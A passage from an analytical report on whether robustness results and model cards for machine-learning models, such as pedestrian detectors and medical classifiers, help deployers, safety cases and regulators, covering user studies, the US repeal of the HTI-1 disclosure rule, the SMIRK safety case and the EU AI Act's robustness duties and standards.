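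All ten doubted that an analyst without special training would understand the ordinary card or know what to do with it, and six thought its language and layout suited engineers better. Three said that even students of the subject can struggle with terms such as "precision" and "recall", which a robustness report for a detector could hardly avoid. One specialist thought the model did well on a particular subgroup, then noticed how few examples the score was based on and changed their mind. If a specialist can make that mistake, a fleet manager reading a table of miss rates probably will too.

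Crisan and colleagues then built a working interactive card and showed it to 20 analysts who used machine-learning models at work but had no formal training in the field. Half programmed regularly, and the rest rarely or never did. The card explained its terms, hid technical details until the reader asked for them, and displayed a warning when a subgroup was small. The performance charts changed when readers typed in their own sentences, uploaded their own data or defined a new subgroup.

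Of the 20 analysts, 18 found this card easier to read and understand than the ordinary one, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four mentioned information overload. Everyone saw the ordinary card first, so some of the improvement may have come from already knowing the model when they read the second. More importantly, these are opinions about how clear a card seemed, and a card that seems clear could still lead people to choose the wrong model. A stricter test would give people the cards of two detectors, describe a site, and count how many choose the detector that would miss fewer pedestrians there.

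The same problem affects any claim that cards increase trust. Crisan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people misunderstood a model's behaviour and trusted it more than it deserved, partly because they tend to defer to automated systems. To encourage "productive skepticism", they designed their card to start with subgroups on which the model might do poorly. If a detector misses people at dusk, a good card should lower a night-time operator's trust, but that card would fail in a study that measured success by higher trust.

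An interactive card could be particularly useful to a deployer. A delivery company could label a few hundred photos from its evening rounds, upload them and see how many pedestrians the detector misses. An interactive card is less suitable for a regulator, who needs a fixed record that every applicant produces in the same way. One of the ten specialists objected on similar grounds, saying that standardisation was essential to a model card and that anything interactive should look different because it brings in the reader's own choices.

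### A legal duty to disclose

Most of the cards in these studies were voluntary. A US federal rule required very similar documentation for certain medical software, but the government has now decided to abolish that requirement after less than two years.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for electronic health records. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) describes the programme as voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, the HTI-1 rule required certified software that offered a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes" of that tool. A typical tool warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or estimates how likely a patient is to return to hospital.

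Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an opinion piece on the rule's repeal, summarises the attributes, which included who built and paid for the tool, who it was meant for, its known risks, its training data, how the developer had validated it, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. People in the industry called the list a model card. The rule also required developers to manage the tools' risks.

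In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop both duties. The California Department of Justice (2026), which opposed the plan, lists four reasons that ONC gave besides the president's executive orders:

- Most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to use the information, and there was no public evidence that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had ever looked at it.
- The expected benefits had not appeared. ONC had once predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis detection alone.
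- The rule applied to makers of certified record software but not to other companies selling similar AI.
- Removing it would reduce the burden on developers and so encourage innovation.

The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026, and both duties end on 28 December. ONC had wanted to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria but removed only 14. It had proposed to revise the criterion containing the two duties rather than remove it, and the final rule drops them as planned. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that developers will no longer face certification audits of how they monitor "model drift", the gradual loss of performance as patients or practices change. Drift is a form of distribution shift, so the repeal removes a check on robustness in use.

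According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. The $1.55 billion in the headline is the estimated saving from all the changes, so it does not show what the cards cost.

### Clinicians and committees

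A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were hospital governance, procurement and safety teams, and that ONC had focused instead on clinicians, such as a doctor on a night shift, who would not study the training data behind a sepsis alert. Those teams could consult the card before the tool went live and later compare the tool's performance with the developer's promises.

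If that is right, we should expect few readers. Suppose five of a hospital's 1,000 clinicians sit on a committee, and each of them reads the card once before the hospital switches the tool on. The card has served its purpose, although 99.5% of the clinicians never opened it. ONC's observation about clinicians is therefore compatible with both views.

ONC's stronger argument was that it knew of no public evidence of the cards leading a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or to test one on its own patients. Committees that used the cards well should have done both from time to time. But the proposal appeared less than a year after the duty began, and hospitals don't normally announce that they have rejected a product. Nobody had looked for such evidence either, which makes its absence less informative. The claim that clinicians lacked time came from the software developers, who also had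 to pay for the cards. Their trade body, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed the final rule in general terms without mentioning the cards.

The evidence on the other side mostly concerns demand for transparency. California's attorney general began asking hospitals about their algorithms in August 2022. Many replied that they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They also said they had little insight into how vendors had built their models, partly because the vendors treated that information as proprietary. The California Department of Justice also cites a 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important.

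People readily agree that transparency is important, but they may not read the documents. The inquiry also began more than two years before the duty took effect, so some of the hospitals may have been describing a time when there were no cards to read. The hospitals' answers show that buyers lacked information, but not that the 31 attributes supplied it.

California's reply to ONC's first point is more persuasive. If readers find the cards difficult, the government could improve them instead of abolishing them. The interviews about interactive cards support this, since most of the analysts found the same kind of information clearer with explanations and a better layout. ONC's third reason, that only some companies have to disclose, is not an argument against cards either, because extending the duty to the others would also remove the unfairness. ONC points out, however, that its legal powers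 are limited.

One of California's examples is an algorithm, examined in a 2019 study, that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for intensive care management. It used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A robustness test would probably have missed this, because such tests compare the model's output with the label, and here the label was wrong. Stating on the model card that the tool predicts costs could have alerted an attentive committee.

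### Acting on what users find

Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic recommends that they do so for every purchase and every update. A large hospital chain can probably insist on this, but small rural hospitals have much less bargaining power. They are also less likely to have the staff to test a tool themselves, so the repeal may hurt them most.

Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often their staff override a tool. Its example is a six-state Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 of every 100 requests, and clinicians approved another 22 after reviewing the remaining 38. In the pilot's first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

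The reversals are not necessarily errors, since a cautious system may be right to pass doubtful cases to a person. Nonalgorithmic adds that the vendors are paid partly from the savings on denied requests, and presents this as the kind of fact the cards were meant to reveal. The Texas figures, by contrast, came from records of actual decisions, so no developer could have put them on a card beforehand. They support monitoring after purchase more than disclosure before it. Similarly, a fleet operator would learn more about ghost braking on its routes from a log of every time a car's emergency brakes engaged for nothing than from a false alarm rate based on the developer's test images.

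### From sepsis alerts to pedestrian detectors

The American rule is the closest thing to a natural experiment on compulsory cards, but a poor one. It took effect for all certified software at once, which left no comparable group without cards, and ONC could point to no published measurements of how hospitals chose tools before and after. It also concerned tools that mostly calculate a risk from a patient's record. The attributes covered validation and performance but did not prescribe tests under blur, low light or attack, so the episode cannot show whether anyone would use results from such tests.

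Designers should be careful about where robustness results appear, because the people using a system may be unable to act on them. Like the doctor on the night shift, the driver of a car with an automatic emergency brake has no time to read a table and no way to act on it. The driver needs a warning light when the camera's view is too poor for the brake to work reliably. Radiographers likewise need an instruction such as "not for portable scanners" more than an AUC for each machine. In both cases, the designer or manufacturer has to read the robustness report and turn it into a safeguard or an instruction.

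Regulators differ from all the readers in these studies because reading the evidence is part of their job. An official reviewing a pedestrian detector can refuse to proceed until the developer supplies missing results, and can ask a statistician to interpret them. The low completion rates on Hugging Face are therefore a much smaller problem for certification than for people who download free models. They still matter if the carmaker buys its detector from a supplier who never ran the tests, or builds on a public model whose card does not describe the training images.

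Neither the interviews nor the download experiment included regulators, so there is no direct evidence of how well they would interpret a robustness report. Regulators could misjudge a small sample, as the specialist did, and a wrong approval would affect every car of that type. Many cards have lacked the results a deployer would need, and it is uncertain whether a fuller card changes what people choose. Designers depend least on model cards because they can test the model themselves.

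## From a model's test results to the safety of a whole system

A car combines several video frames, and often several sensors, before braking, so a detector that misses pedestrians in 5% of frames will not make the car brake late in 5% of its encounters with them. Some of the detector's errors have no effect, and a monitor may switch the system off before others do. The fourth premise behind robustness reports, that a model's results are relevant to the safety of the system, is therefore useful only if a designer can work out how an error rate translates into accidents.

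### Three missed frames

Suppose a car has three frames in which to find a pedestrian, and it brakes late only if the detector misses all three. The detector misses 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of braking late is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But if fog causes the misses and hides the pedestrian in either all three frames or none, the chance is close to 5%, or 1 in 20. The model card would give the same miss rate in both cases, although late braking is about 400 times as common in the second.

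Real detectors probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a detector misses 80% of frames in fog and just under 2% in clear weather, and 4% of encounters take place in fog. The average miss rate is again 5%. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, about 2% of encounters end in a late brake, nearly all of them in fog. A designer needs separate results for fog, not just the average, to do this calculation.

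The 2% result would still be too low if the detector misses some pedestrians, such as those in dark coats, in every foggy frame. To find this out, the developer has to test the detector on video and publish how often it misses the same pedestrian in consecutive frames. A benchmark of unrelated photographs, such as ImageNet-C, can't measure this.

The published results for SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, show how large the effect can be. Its detector alone missed about 0.14% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would have contained two or more. The actual share was 0.13%, about 70 times that.

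Combining frames can also delay a system's response. A car that brakes only after a second detection will react to fewer false alarms, but at ten frames a second and 70 km/h it travels almost two metres further before braking.

### Several sensors

A second sensor has the same limitation. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of pedestrians. The probability that both miss the same one is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

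where *p* is the miss rate and *ρ* the correlation between the two sensors' misses. With no correlation, the result is 0.01%. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 0.11%, eleven times as much.

If sensors failed independently, developers could test each one separately and multiply two modest failure rates to get a tiny rate of both failing at once. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes that the correlation between failures would have to be extremely low for redundancy to solve the testing problem. Its preliminary results suggest that developers can't assume independence, even when neural networks use different sources of data. The results don't directly apply to a camera combined with radar or lidar (a laser scanner), because those sensors differ more in how they work.

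Combining a camera with radar helps in some conditions, such as when low sun blinds the camera but the radar can still measure distances. But according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), sensors may not fail independently when software freezes or delays their data before the system combines them, or when they are wrongly calibrated. A calibration fault shifts where objects appear to be, while each sensor still seems to work normally. A robustness report that covers only blurred and darkened camera images would not reveal either problem.

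### Harmless errors and harmful successes

Some errors in a model test would do no harm on the road. In the SMIRK tests, a detection counted as a false positive if its box overlapped the true box by less than half. With the monitor on, most of the remaining false positives within 80 metres were detections of distant children with badly fitting boxes. Borg and colleagues point out that the car should brake for such a child, so the model's false positive rate overstates the danger of ghost braking.

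A correct detection can also fail to prevent a collision. Borg and colleagues tested the complete brake in 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians. It reacted in the first possible frame every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios, and a better detector would not have changed either outcome. In one scenario, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the brakes hardly reduced the car's speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact.

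*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) provides the clearest evidence against a simple link between a model's test results and the safety of the whole system. It describes tests on a real vehicle with disturbed camera or lidar data. Under some disturbances, the detector degraded badly but the vehicle completed its run at every strength. Others had only a modest effect on the detector but caused early failures, in one case after 10% of the run. One lidar disturbance led to a failure although the detector's output was almost normal. Strong degradation of the detector was "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the system to fail. Tests on one vehicle can't show how common such mismatches are, but they show that a designer can't assume a detector with a better score will make the car safer.

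One way to make the link explicit is to identify dangerous patterns of error. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a template for this, based on "hazardous misperception patterns". In the three-frame example, the pattern would be three consecutive misses of a pedestrian in the car's path. One part of the argument deals with how the car moves and which patterns would put someone at risk, and the other shows that the perception component produces those patterns rarely enough. If the designer replaces the detector, the analysis of the car's movement can largely stay the same. To be useful here, a robustness report would have to state how often the dangerous patterns occurred under each condition.

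### The safety case and the six stages of AMLAS

The usual place for such reasoning is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It starts with a claim, such as "the brake is safe on rural roads in daylight", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for the machine-learning part of a safety case. They developed it at the University of York, and it has six stages:

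1. Scoping: the developer starts with the dangers of the whole system and decides which safety requirements apply to the machine-learning component. If a radar or a clinician checks the model's answers, these requirements can be less demanding. Robustness results don't enter yet, but the description of the operating conditions determines which ones will matter.
2. Requirements: the developer turns the safety requirements into measurable ones for the model. They must always include robustness. For example, a detector might have to find people in any pose and at any light level it will meet in use. This stage sets the pass mark for the robustness results.
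3. Data: the developer collects separate data for development, internal tests and final verification, and checks that they cover the conditions. This can be a huge task. For 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, there are 16,856 combinations. The verification data should focus on difficult but realistic cases.
4. Learning: the developer trains several models, tests them internally and records the reasons for each decision. Robustness results guide the work at this stage. If a model does badly in bright sunlight, the team may have to go back and collect more sunny images.
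5. Verification: people sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on data the developers have never had, or prove some of its properties mathematically. This is where most of a robustness report would belong. A blur test counts for more if the tester can relate the amount of blur to something real, such as dirt on the lens. Hawkins and colleagues see little use in a proof that an answer survives pixel changes of less than 0.06 if the reader needs to know about rain.
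6. Deployment: the developer installs the model and tests the whole system in realistic scenarios. Known weaknesses go into a log of erroneous behaviour, and the developer has to show that the system notices these errors and responds acceptably.

For the last stage, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that can't reach the required accuracy of 80% in every frame, so the car uses the majority result from a series of frames. If the detector were right in 80% of frames and its errors were independent, the majority of five frames would be right 94% of the time. If all five frames tended to fail together, the figure would stay at 80%. The example doesn't mention independence, and a designer who followed it without checking for runs of errors could greatly overestimate the benefit.

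AMLAS also leaves it to experts in the field or regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable. The 2021 guidance mainly covers models trained on labelled examples, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error.

### The published safety case for SMIRK

Borg and colleagues followed all six stages of AMLAS for SMIRK and published the 34 documents and data sets that the method calls for. They believe they were the first to apply the complete method without any of its inventors taking part.

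SMIRK's developers kept the operating conditions as easy as possible: clear daytime weather, clean sensors, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. Their robustness requirements therefore concern variation in pedestrians rather than weather, and the detector must find people of any size and appearance in any upright pose. Results for fog or darkness would have been irrelevant to the safety argument, because SMIRK isn't meant to operate in either. But the designer of a real braking system could use such results earlier, to decide which conditions to exclude.

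A separate team tested the detector on 208,884 simulated images, with and without the monitor that rejects unfamiliar objects.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
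| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detection rates in the first row look low given how few misses there were, because the total includes images without a pedestrian. SMIRK also met its requirements for speed and for locating pedestrians. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, within the limit of 50.

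The last row contains a discrepancy. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, but the table of results applies a limit of 3%. The measured 2.3% meets only the looser limit, but Borg and colleagues conclude that the system met all its requirements. Two of the organisations' formal inspections had covered the requirements and the data plan, so even a careful review process can fail to catch such a mismatch. Outsiders can find it only because the whole case is public.

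In the scenarios with simple shapes such as cones and cubes on a collision course, the complete system never braked for a falsely detected person. This result is weaker than it looks because the simulated world contained hardly anything else that a detector could mistake for a person. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to specify such negative examples when the data come from a simulator.

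The researchers claim their safety case shows that the machine-learning component is safe within its narrow operating conditions. They have not systematically examined how the case would apply to a real vehicle, but they expect the data and deployment stages to change most. They ran all the tests in one simulator, and in their earlier work, very similar scenarios gave considerably different results in a different simulator. Every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature. The safety case leaves out deliberate attacks and the influence of other driver-assistance systems. Pedestrians only partly in the picture also remain hard to detect, and the detector found 78% of them with the monitor on.

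### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

A robustness report can show the conditions under which a model fails, and a monitor can check for those conditions while the system is running. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector approved only for daylight. The car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when the light falls below a set threshold. Designers could use a robustness curve to choose that threshold.

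Recognising unfamiliar objects is harder. SMIRK's monitor compresses and reconstructs the part of the image that contains a detected pedestrian. The reconstruction tends to be worse for things that weren't in the training images, so the monitor rejects a detection if the error is too large. Without this check, SMIRK would have exceeded its limit on false positives. But the check also raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed a pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

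A male construction worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. The verification images contained only two other figures, a businesswoman and a child. The people in the training images wore casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably rejected the construction worker because of his clothes. Each figure appeared in the same simulated scenes, so he was in about a third of the close images. On that basis, the system missed him in 8% to 9% of the close images that showed him. This exceeds the 7% limit, although the system's average across all figures was well below it. Borg and colleagues confirmed separately that the system met the limits for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but they did not do the same for the construction worker.

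The monitor also makes misses last longer. Once it rejects an object, SMIRK treats that object as unfamiliar in all later frames, so a single wrong rejection removes the benefit of having several frames. Because the monitor only examines objects that the detector has reported as pedestrians, it can prevent unnecessary braking but can't recover a pedestrian the detector missed. Borg and colleagues first tried feeding it the entire image, which looked promising for noticing nightfall or heavy fog but didn't work for rejecting cones and cubes, because they were too small compared with the background. A real car might therefore need one monitor for the whole image and another for detected objects.

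Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how many wrong answers they catch, rather than how many unfamiliar inputs, because a detector may handle an unusual image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. The right response also depends on the cause. A backup sensor can help when a camera is faulty, but not when a detector trained in summer has to detect people in winter coats. If a dog crosses the road and the model has no category for dogs, trying again won't produce the right label, so the car needs a response that doesn't depend on one. A deliberate attack that fools the model is likely to fool a general-purpose monitor too.

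A monitor can therefore complement a robustness report, but it also adds errors of its own, so it needs testing too. If a developer supplies a model with a monitor, the report should give results with and without the monitor, preferably for each group of people and each condition.

### A safety case or a component report

There is a good argument that only a safety case can justify approval. Hawkins and colleagues hold that safety considerations are meaningful only within the wider system and its operating context. A detector that misses 5% of frames might be acceptable as a backup for an attentive driver but unacceptable in a driverless bus. More thorough testing of the detector can't remove this difference, because the difference is in the vehicle. In the vehicle tests, a fixed limit on component scores would also have rejected some disturbed systems that completed their runs and accepted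 others that failed. Such a limit would reward developers for improving the score even when this didn't improve the car.

The main reply is that someone has to supply the evidence for the safety case. The data and learning stages of AMLAS call for the training data and a record of the development decisions. A company that buys a model may get neither, and one that downloads a free model may have nobody to ask. With a standard robustness report, the system's designers would at least know which conditions the developer tested and how the model did in each, even if they couldn't contact the developer. They could then exclude conditions, set the monitor's thresholds and choose a second sensor that works where the camera does not. Du and colleagues, who proposed the Vision Checklist tests, expected model cards with such results to provide "particularly valuable evidence" for safety assurance.

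This reply is convincing about the designer's choices, but it doesn't show that the report can replace the safety case. The usual single-image scores leave out runs of consecutive misses and failures shared with the radar, which made the largest difference in the calculations above. A designer who has the model can fill these gaps by testing it independently on video from the actual vehicle. The missing training records are harder to replace, although a detailed datasheet for the training data would help.

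The SMIRK case also shows why regulators shouldn't treat a safety case as proof. The company that wants approval usually writes the argument and chooses much of the evidence. A standard report could make that argument easier to challenge, because a regulator could compare the company's miss rate in fog with the one the model's developer published. It therefore makes sense for regulators to accept the report as evidence within a safety case, but not to approve a system based on the report alone.

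### Who is responsible

Suppose a car with an approved automatic emergency brake hits a pedestrian in fog. The detector's developer had published its poor results in fog. The brake supplier chose the confidence threshold, the carmaker decided not to add a fog monitor, and the regulator accepted the safety case. The driver was supposed to be watching the road. The robustness report could help an investigator establish what each of them knew, but it wouldn't settle who should be held responsible for the injury.

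Du and colleagues concede this, citing the "many hands" problem, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible when many engineers, designers and data scientists have contributed to a system. Having a regulator review the model doesn't remove that difficulty. Du and colleagues also describe a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is morally or legally accountable for the harm. They think the gap widens as organisations use more technology they have neither built nor tested. Those organisations are often the ones that would depend most on a model card.

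Agreeing on who is responsible would still leave questions open. Du and colleagues add that it is unclear how to divide responsibility between individuals and their organisations, whom the responsible parties must answer to, and what they owe the people affected. In largely unregulated fields, such as automated hiring, it is also unclear who decides whether a model's errors are acceptable.

Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK's industry partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest they were liable, even though the brake exists only in a simulator. They also report that legal discussions can completely stall such projects. The team therefore largely removed the records of which partner contributed what, and accepted that this weakened the validity of its work.

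## What certification rules ask for in medicine, aviation, road vehicles and EU law

A company that sells a pneumonia classifier in the European Union will soon have to document how robust the classifier is, but no rule specifies which tests to run or what score is good enough. A car with an automatic emergency brake must pass specified tests with a set pass mark, but these test the whole car on a track, and the maker doesn't have to report how blur or fog affects the car's detector. The fifth premise is that certification rules have a place for a robustness report, and whether it holds depends a good deal on the product.

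### The robustness duty in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, an EU law of 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are regulated products that need an outside assessment, or safety components of such products. Others are high-risk because they are meant for a use on a list of sensitive uses, which includes biometrics and road traffic management.

*Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise in the system or in its surroundings. The company responsible for the system, which the Act calls the provider, may achieve this with a backup, so a second sensor could count towards robustness.

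The article does not specify a test or a required score. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that legislators knew of none they could prescribe. Two companies could therefore test their classifiers with different amounts of blur, and both could argue that their results were appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies several legal shortcomings in these provisions.

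The Act is more specific about documents. Article 11 requires a technical file, which under Annex IV must include the metrics used for robustness, the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and an explanation of why the metrics suit the system. The provider must also describe any trade-offs it made and any pre-trained models it took from other companies. It could take much of this from a good model card.

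The file must contain the test logs and "all test reports", with each report dated and signed by the people responsible. A provider that ran 20 robustness tests may not submit only the best report. An assessor can't easily notice a missing report, but the logs and signatures are safeguards that a voluntary model card lacks.

The deployer gets a shorter document, the instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must state the level of robustness the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For a pneumonia classifier, this might be an AUC for each type of scanner and a warning about portable machines. Article 15 requires the instructions to declare accuracy but doesn't mention declaring robustness, so someone who read only that article could miss this duty.

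The AI Act covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity instead. Vision Checklist puts attacks and occluded patches in the same report, but a provider would use the PGD results to support the cybersecurity requirement and the occlusion results to support a different one. Some products may not need separate proof of cybersecurity, because the AI Act treats a system as meeting its cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products. Medical devices and cars are outside that law, so their makers can't use this route.

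### Models from other suppliers

The company that sells the finished system often did not train the model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act's rules for this situation in July 2026. A provider and the supplier of its model must have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Breaking this duty can now lead to a fine.

The duty does not apply to suppliers who publish a component under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A company that builds diagnostic software on an open-source X-ray classifier therefore can't use this rule to obtain robustness results from the classifier's developer. It has to test the classifier itself or rely on the model card. Liang and colleagues found that most model cards on Hugging Face had no evaluation section, so the company would often have to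 run the tests.

A similar duty applies when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by giving it a new purpose. The original developer must then provide technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it clearly stated beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A disclaimer in the documentation could therefore have legal value for the developer, while leaving the other company with less information about robustness.

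### Self-assessment and outside assessment

The kind of product determines who reads its technical file before it goes on sale. According to *Article 43*, providers of most systems on the list of sensitive uses assess their own compliance. Providers of biometric systems may choose to do so only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where those are lacking, common specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products.

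EU medical device law normally requires a notified body to assess diagnostic software. The July amendment keeps that procedure and adds the AI Act's requirements, so the same organisation can examine the clinical evidence and the robustness results together. Notified bodies with the relevant expertise can start under their existing designation, but they must apply for a new one by 28 January 2028.

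This is the Act's most favourable arrangement for a robustness report, because a competent outside body has to examine the results and can ask for more. That body still has no number to compare them with, so much depends on how demanding it is. Two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about a classifier whose AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.72 at a second hospital.

The amendment also lets small and medium-sized companies, and some larger ones, submit the technical file on a simplified form. The Commission has to design the form, and notified bodies have to accept it. If it has only one box for robustness, an assessor may get a sentence instead of the table that a full file would have contained.

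The public sees little of this, because the technical file is for authorities and notified bodies and the instructions are for deployers. Providers of many of the listed systems must put their instructions in a public EU database, but this rule does not cover medical devices, and systems for road traffic go into national registers instead.

### Three places for the same detector

Suppose a company sells one pedestrian detector for three uses. A city installs it at a crossing to keep the traffic lights red while someone is still on the road. A warehouse uses it in a driverless forklift, and a carmaker uses it in an emergency brake.

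At the crossing, the detector is a safety component in road traffic management. The AI Act applies in full, and the provider assesses itself.

The rules differ for the car because the laws on motor vehicles are in "Section B" of the Act's list of product laws, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*. Articles 11, 13 and 15 do not apply directly to products in that section. The EU is supposed to build similar requirements into the vehicle laws over time. Until it does, the carmaker has no duty under the AI Act to report the detector's robustness. Drones are also in Section B.

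The July amendment moved machinery, including the forklift, from Section A, where the AI Act applies in full, to Section B. The Commission now has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the Act.

Treating vehicles separately makes sense because they already have approval authorities and test tracks. But as a result, the Act's robustness duty applies directly to the detector on the pole and not to the one in the car, where a missed detection is at least as dangerous.

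The same could partly happen with medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's duties because a product law already gives equal or better protection. These limits may include the duties in Articles 13 and 15. The Commission must not lower the overall level of protection, but a general duty in device law to prove performance could look equivalent without requiring any test results on blurred images or images from another scanner.

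### Later deadlines

The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems:

| System | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as the detector at the crossing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as diagnostic software | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment gives the late arrival of technical standards as a main reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

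Older products can stay exempt for much longer. A company that lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, provided the design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore buy a pneumonia classifier in 2032 that has never had to meet Article 15. The rule may also discourage improvement, because a maker that redesigns its classifier to handle poor images better could lose the exemption.

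### The missing robustness standard

Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, were supposed to fill in what the Act leaves open. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission asked for separate specifications on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among other topics. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, the standard will have an annex that shows which clause corresponds to which legal requirement.

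The first results concern how companies organise their work. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the listing of EN 18286, a standard on quality management. A company can follow that standard fully and still have a detector that misses people at dusk.

Robustness is much further behind. The standards bodies originally planned to cover it with accuracy in the second part of EN 18229, a series on trustworthy AI, but they have since divided the material differently:

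| Part of EN 18229 | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Draft published in May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | Draft dated January 2027 |
| 4 | Accuracy | In preparation |
| 5 | Robustness | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |

The start date for Part 5 comes from DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2027), a project page of the German standards institute. That date is two days after the first high-risk duties were originally supposed to apply. The page still lists Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary below it describes a standard on transparency, so Part 2 probably does not contain the robustness tests its title suggests.

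If the work takes as long as it has for the other parts, the standard may not be ready by December 2027. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European bodies in charge, have introduced an exceptional shortcut for AI standards. They circulate a draft for comment and a vote by their national members. If the vote is positive, they publish the standard without the usual final vote and address the comments in the next version. This saves time, but if the robustness standard is published this way, companies could get a presumption of conformity from a first version with known faults.

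The standard on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, is further along. It covers adversarial examples and, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, will contain objective criteria for judging whether a protective measure is good enough. According to iTeh's *prEN 18282*, the draft went out for comment in May 2026 and the publication date is 12 January 2027. Europe may therefore have agreed criteria for defences against an attacker's invisible pixel changes well before it has any for fog, which is the more common problem on most roads.

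The Commission can issue common specifications when standards are late, but its officials told EU lawmakers that they were not considering this, according to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*. Until the standards are ready, companies can use national advice, such as the robustness guide that Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published for this period. The guide isn't binding, and it refers readers to Part 2 of EN 18229 under its old title.

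Outsiders also find it hard to follow what the committees are doing. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November to make the process more open. Openness matters for robustness because the committees will in effect decide how much fog a detector has to cope with, or leave that decision to each company.

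### ISO/IEC 24029

An international series on the robustness of neural networks covers methods rather than limits. Part 1, a technical report from ISO (2021), gives background on existing ways to assess robustness. Part 2 covers formal methods of proof. Part 3, on statistical methods, was a draft in February 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2026).

The series could help make two developers' reports comparable, because both could follow and cite the same procedure. A regulator would still have to decide which perturbations matter for an X-ray or a street scene. The draft of Part 3 describes its scope as a methodology for assessing robustness properties, so a developer can follow it carefully and still report a very poor result, which is appropriate for a method standard.

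### Diagnostic software in the United States

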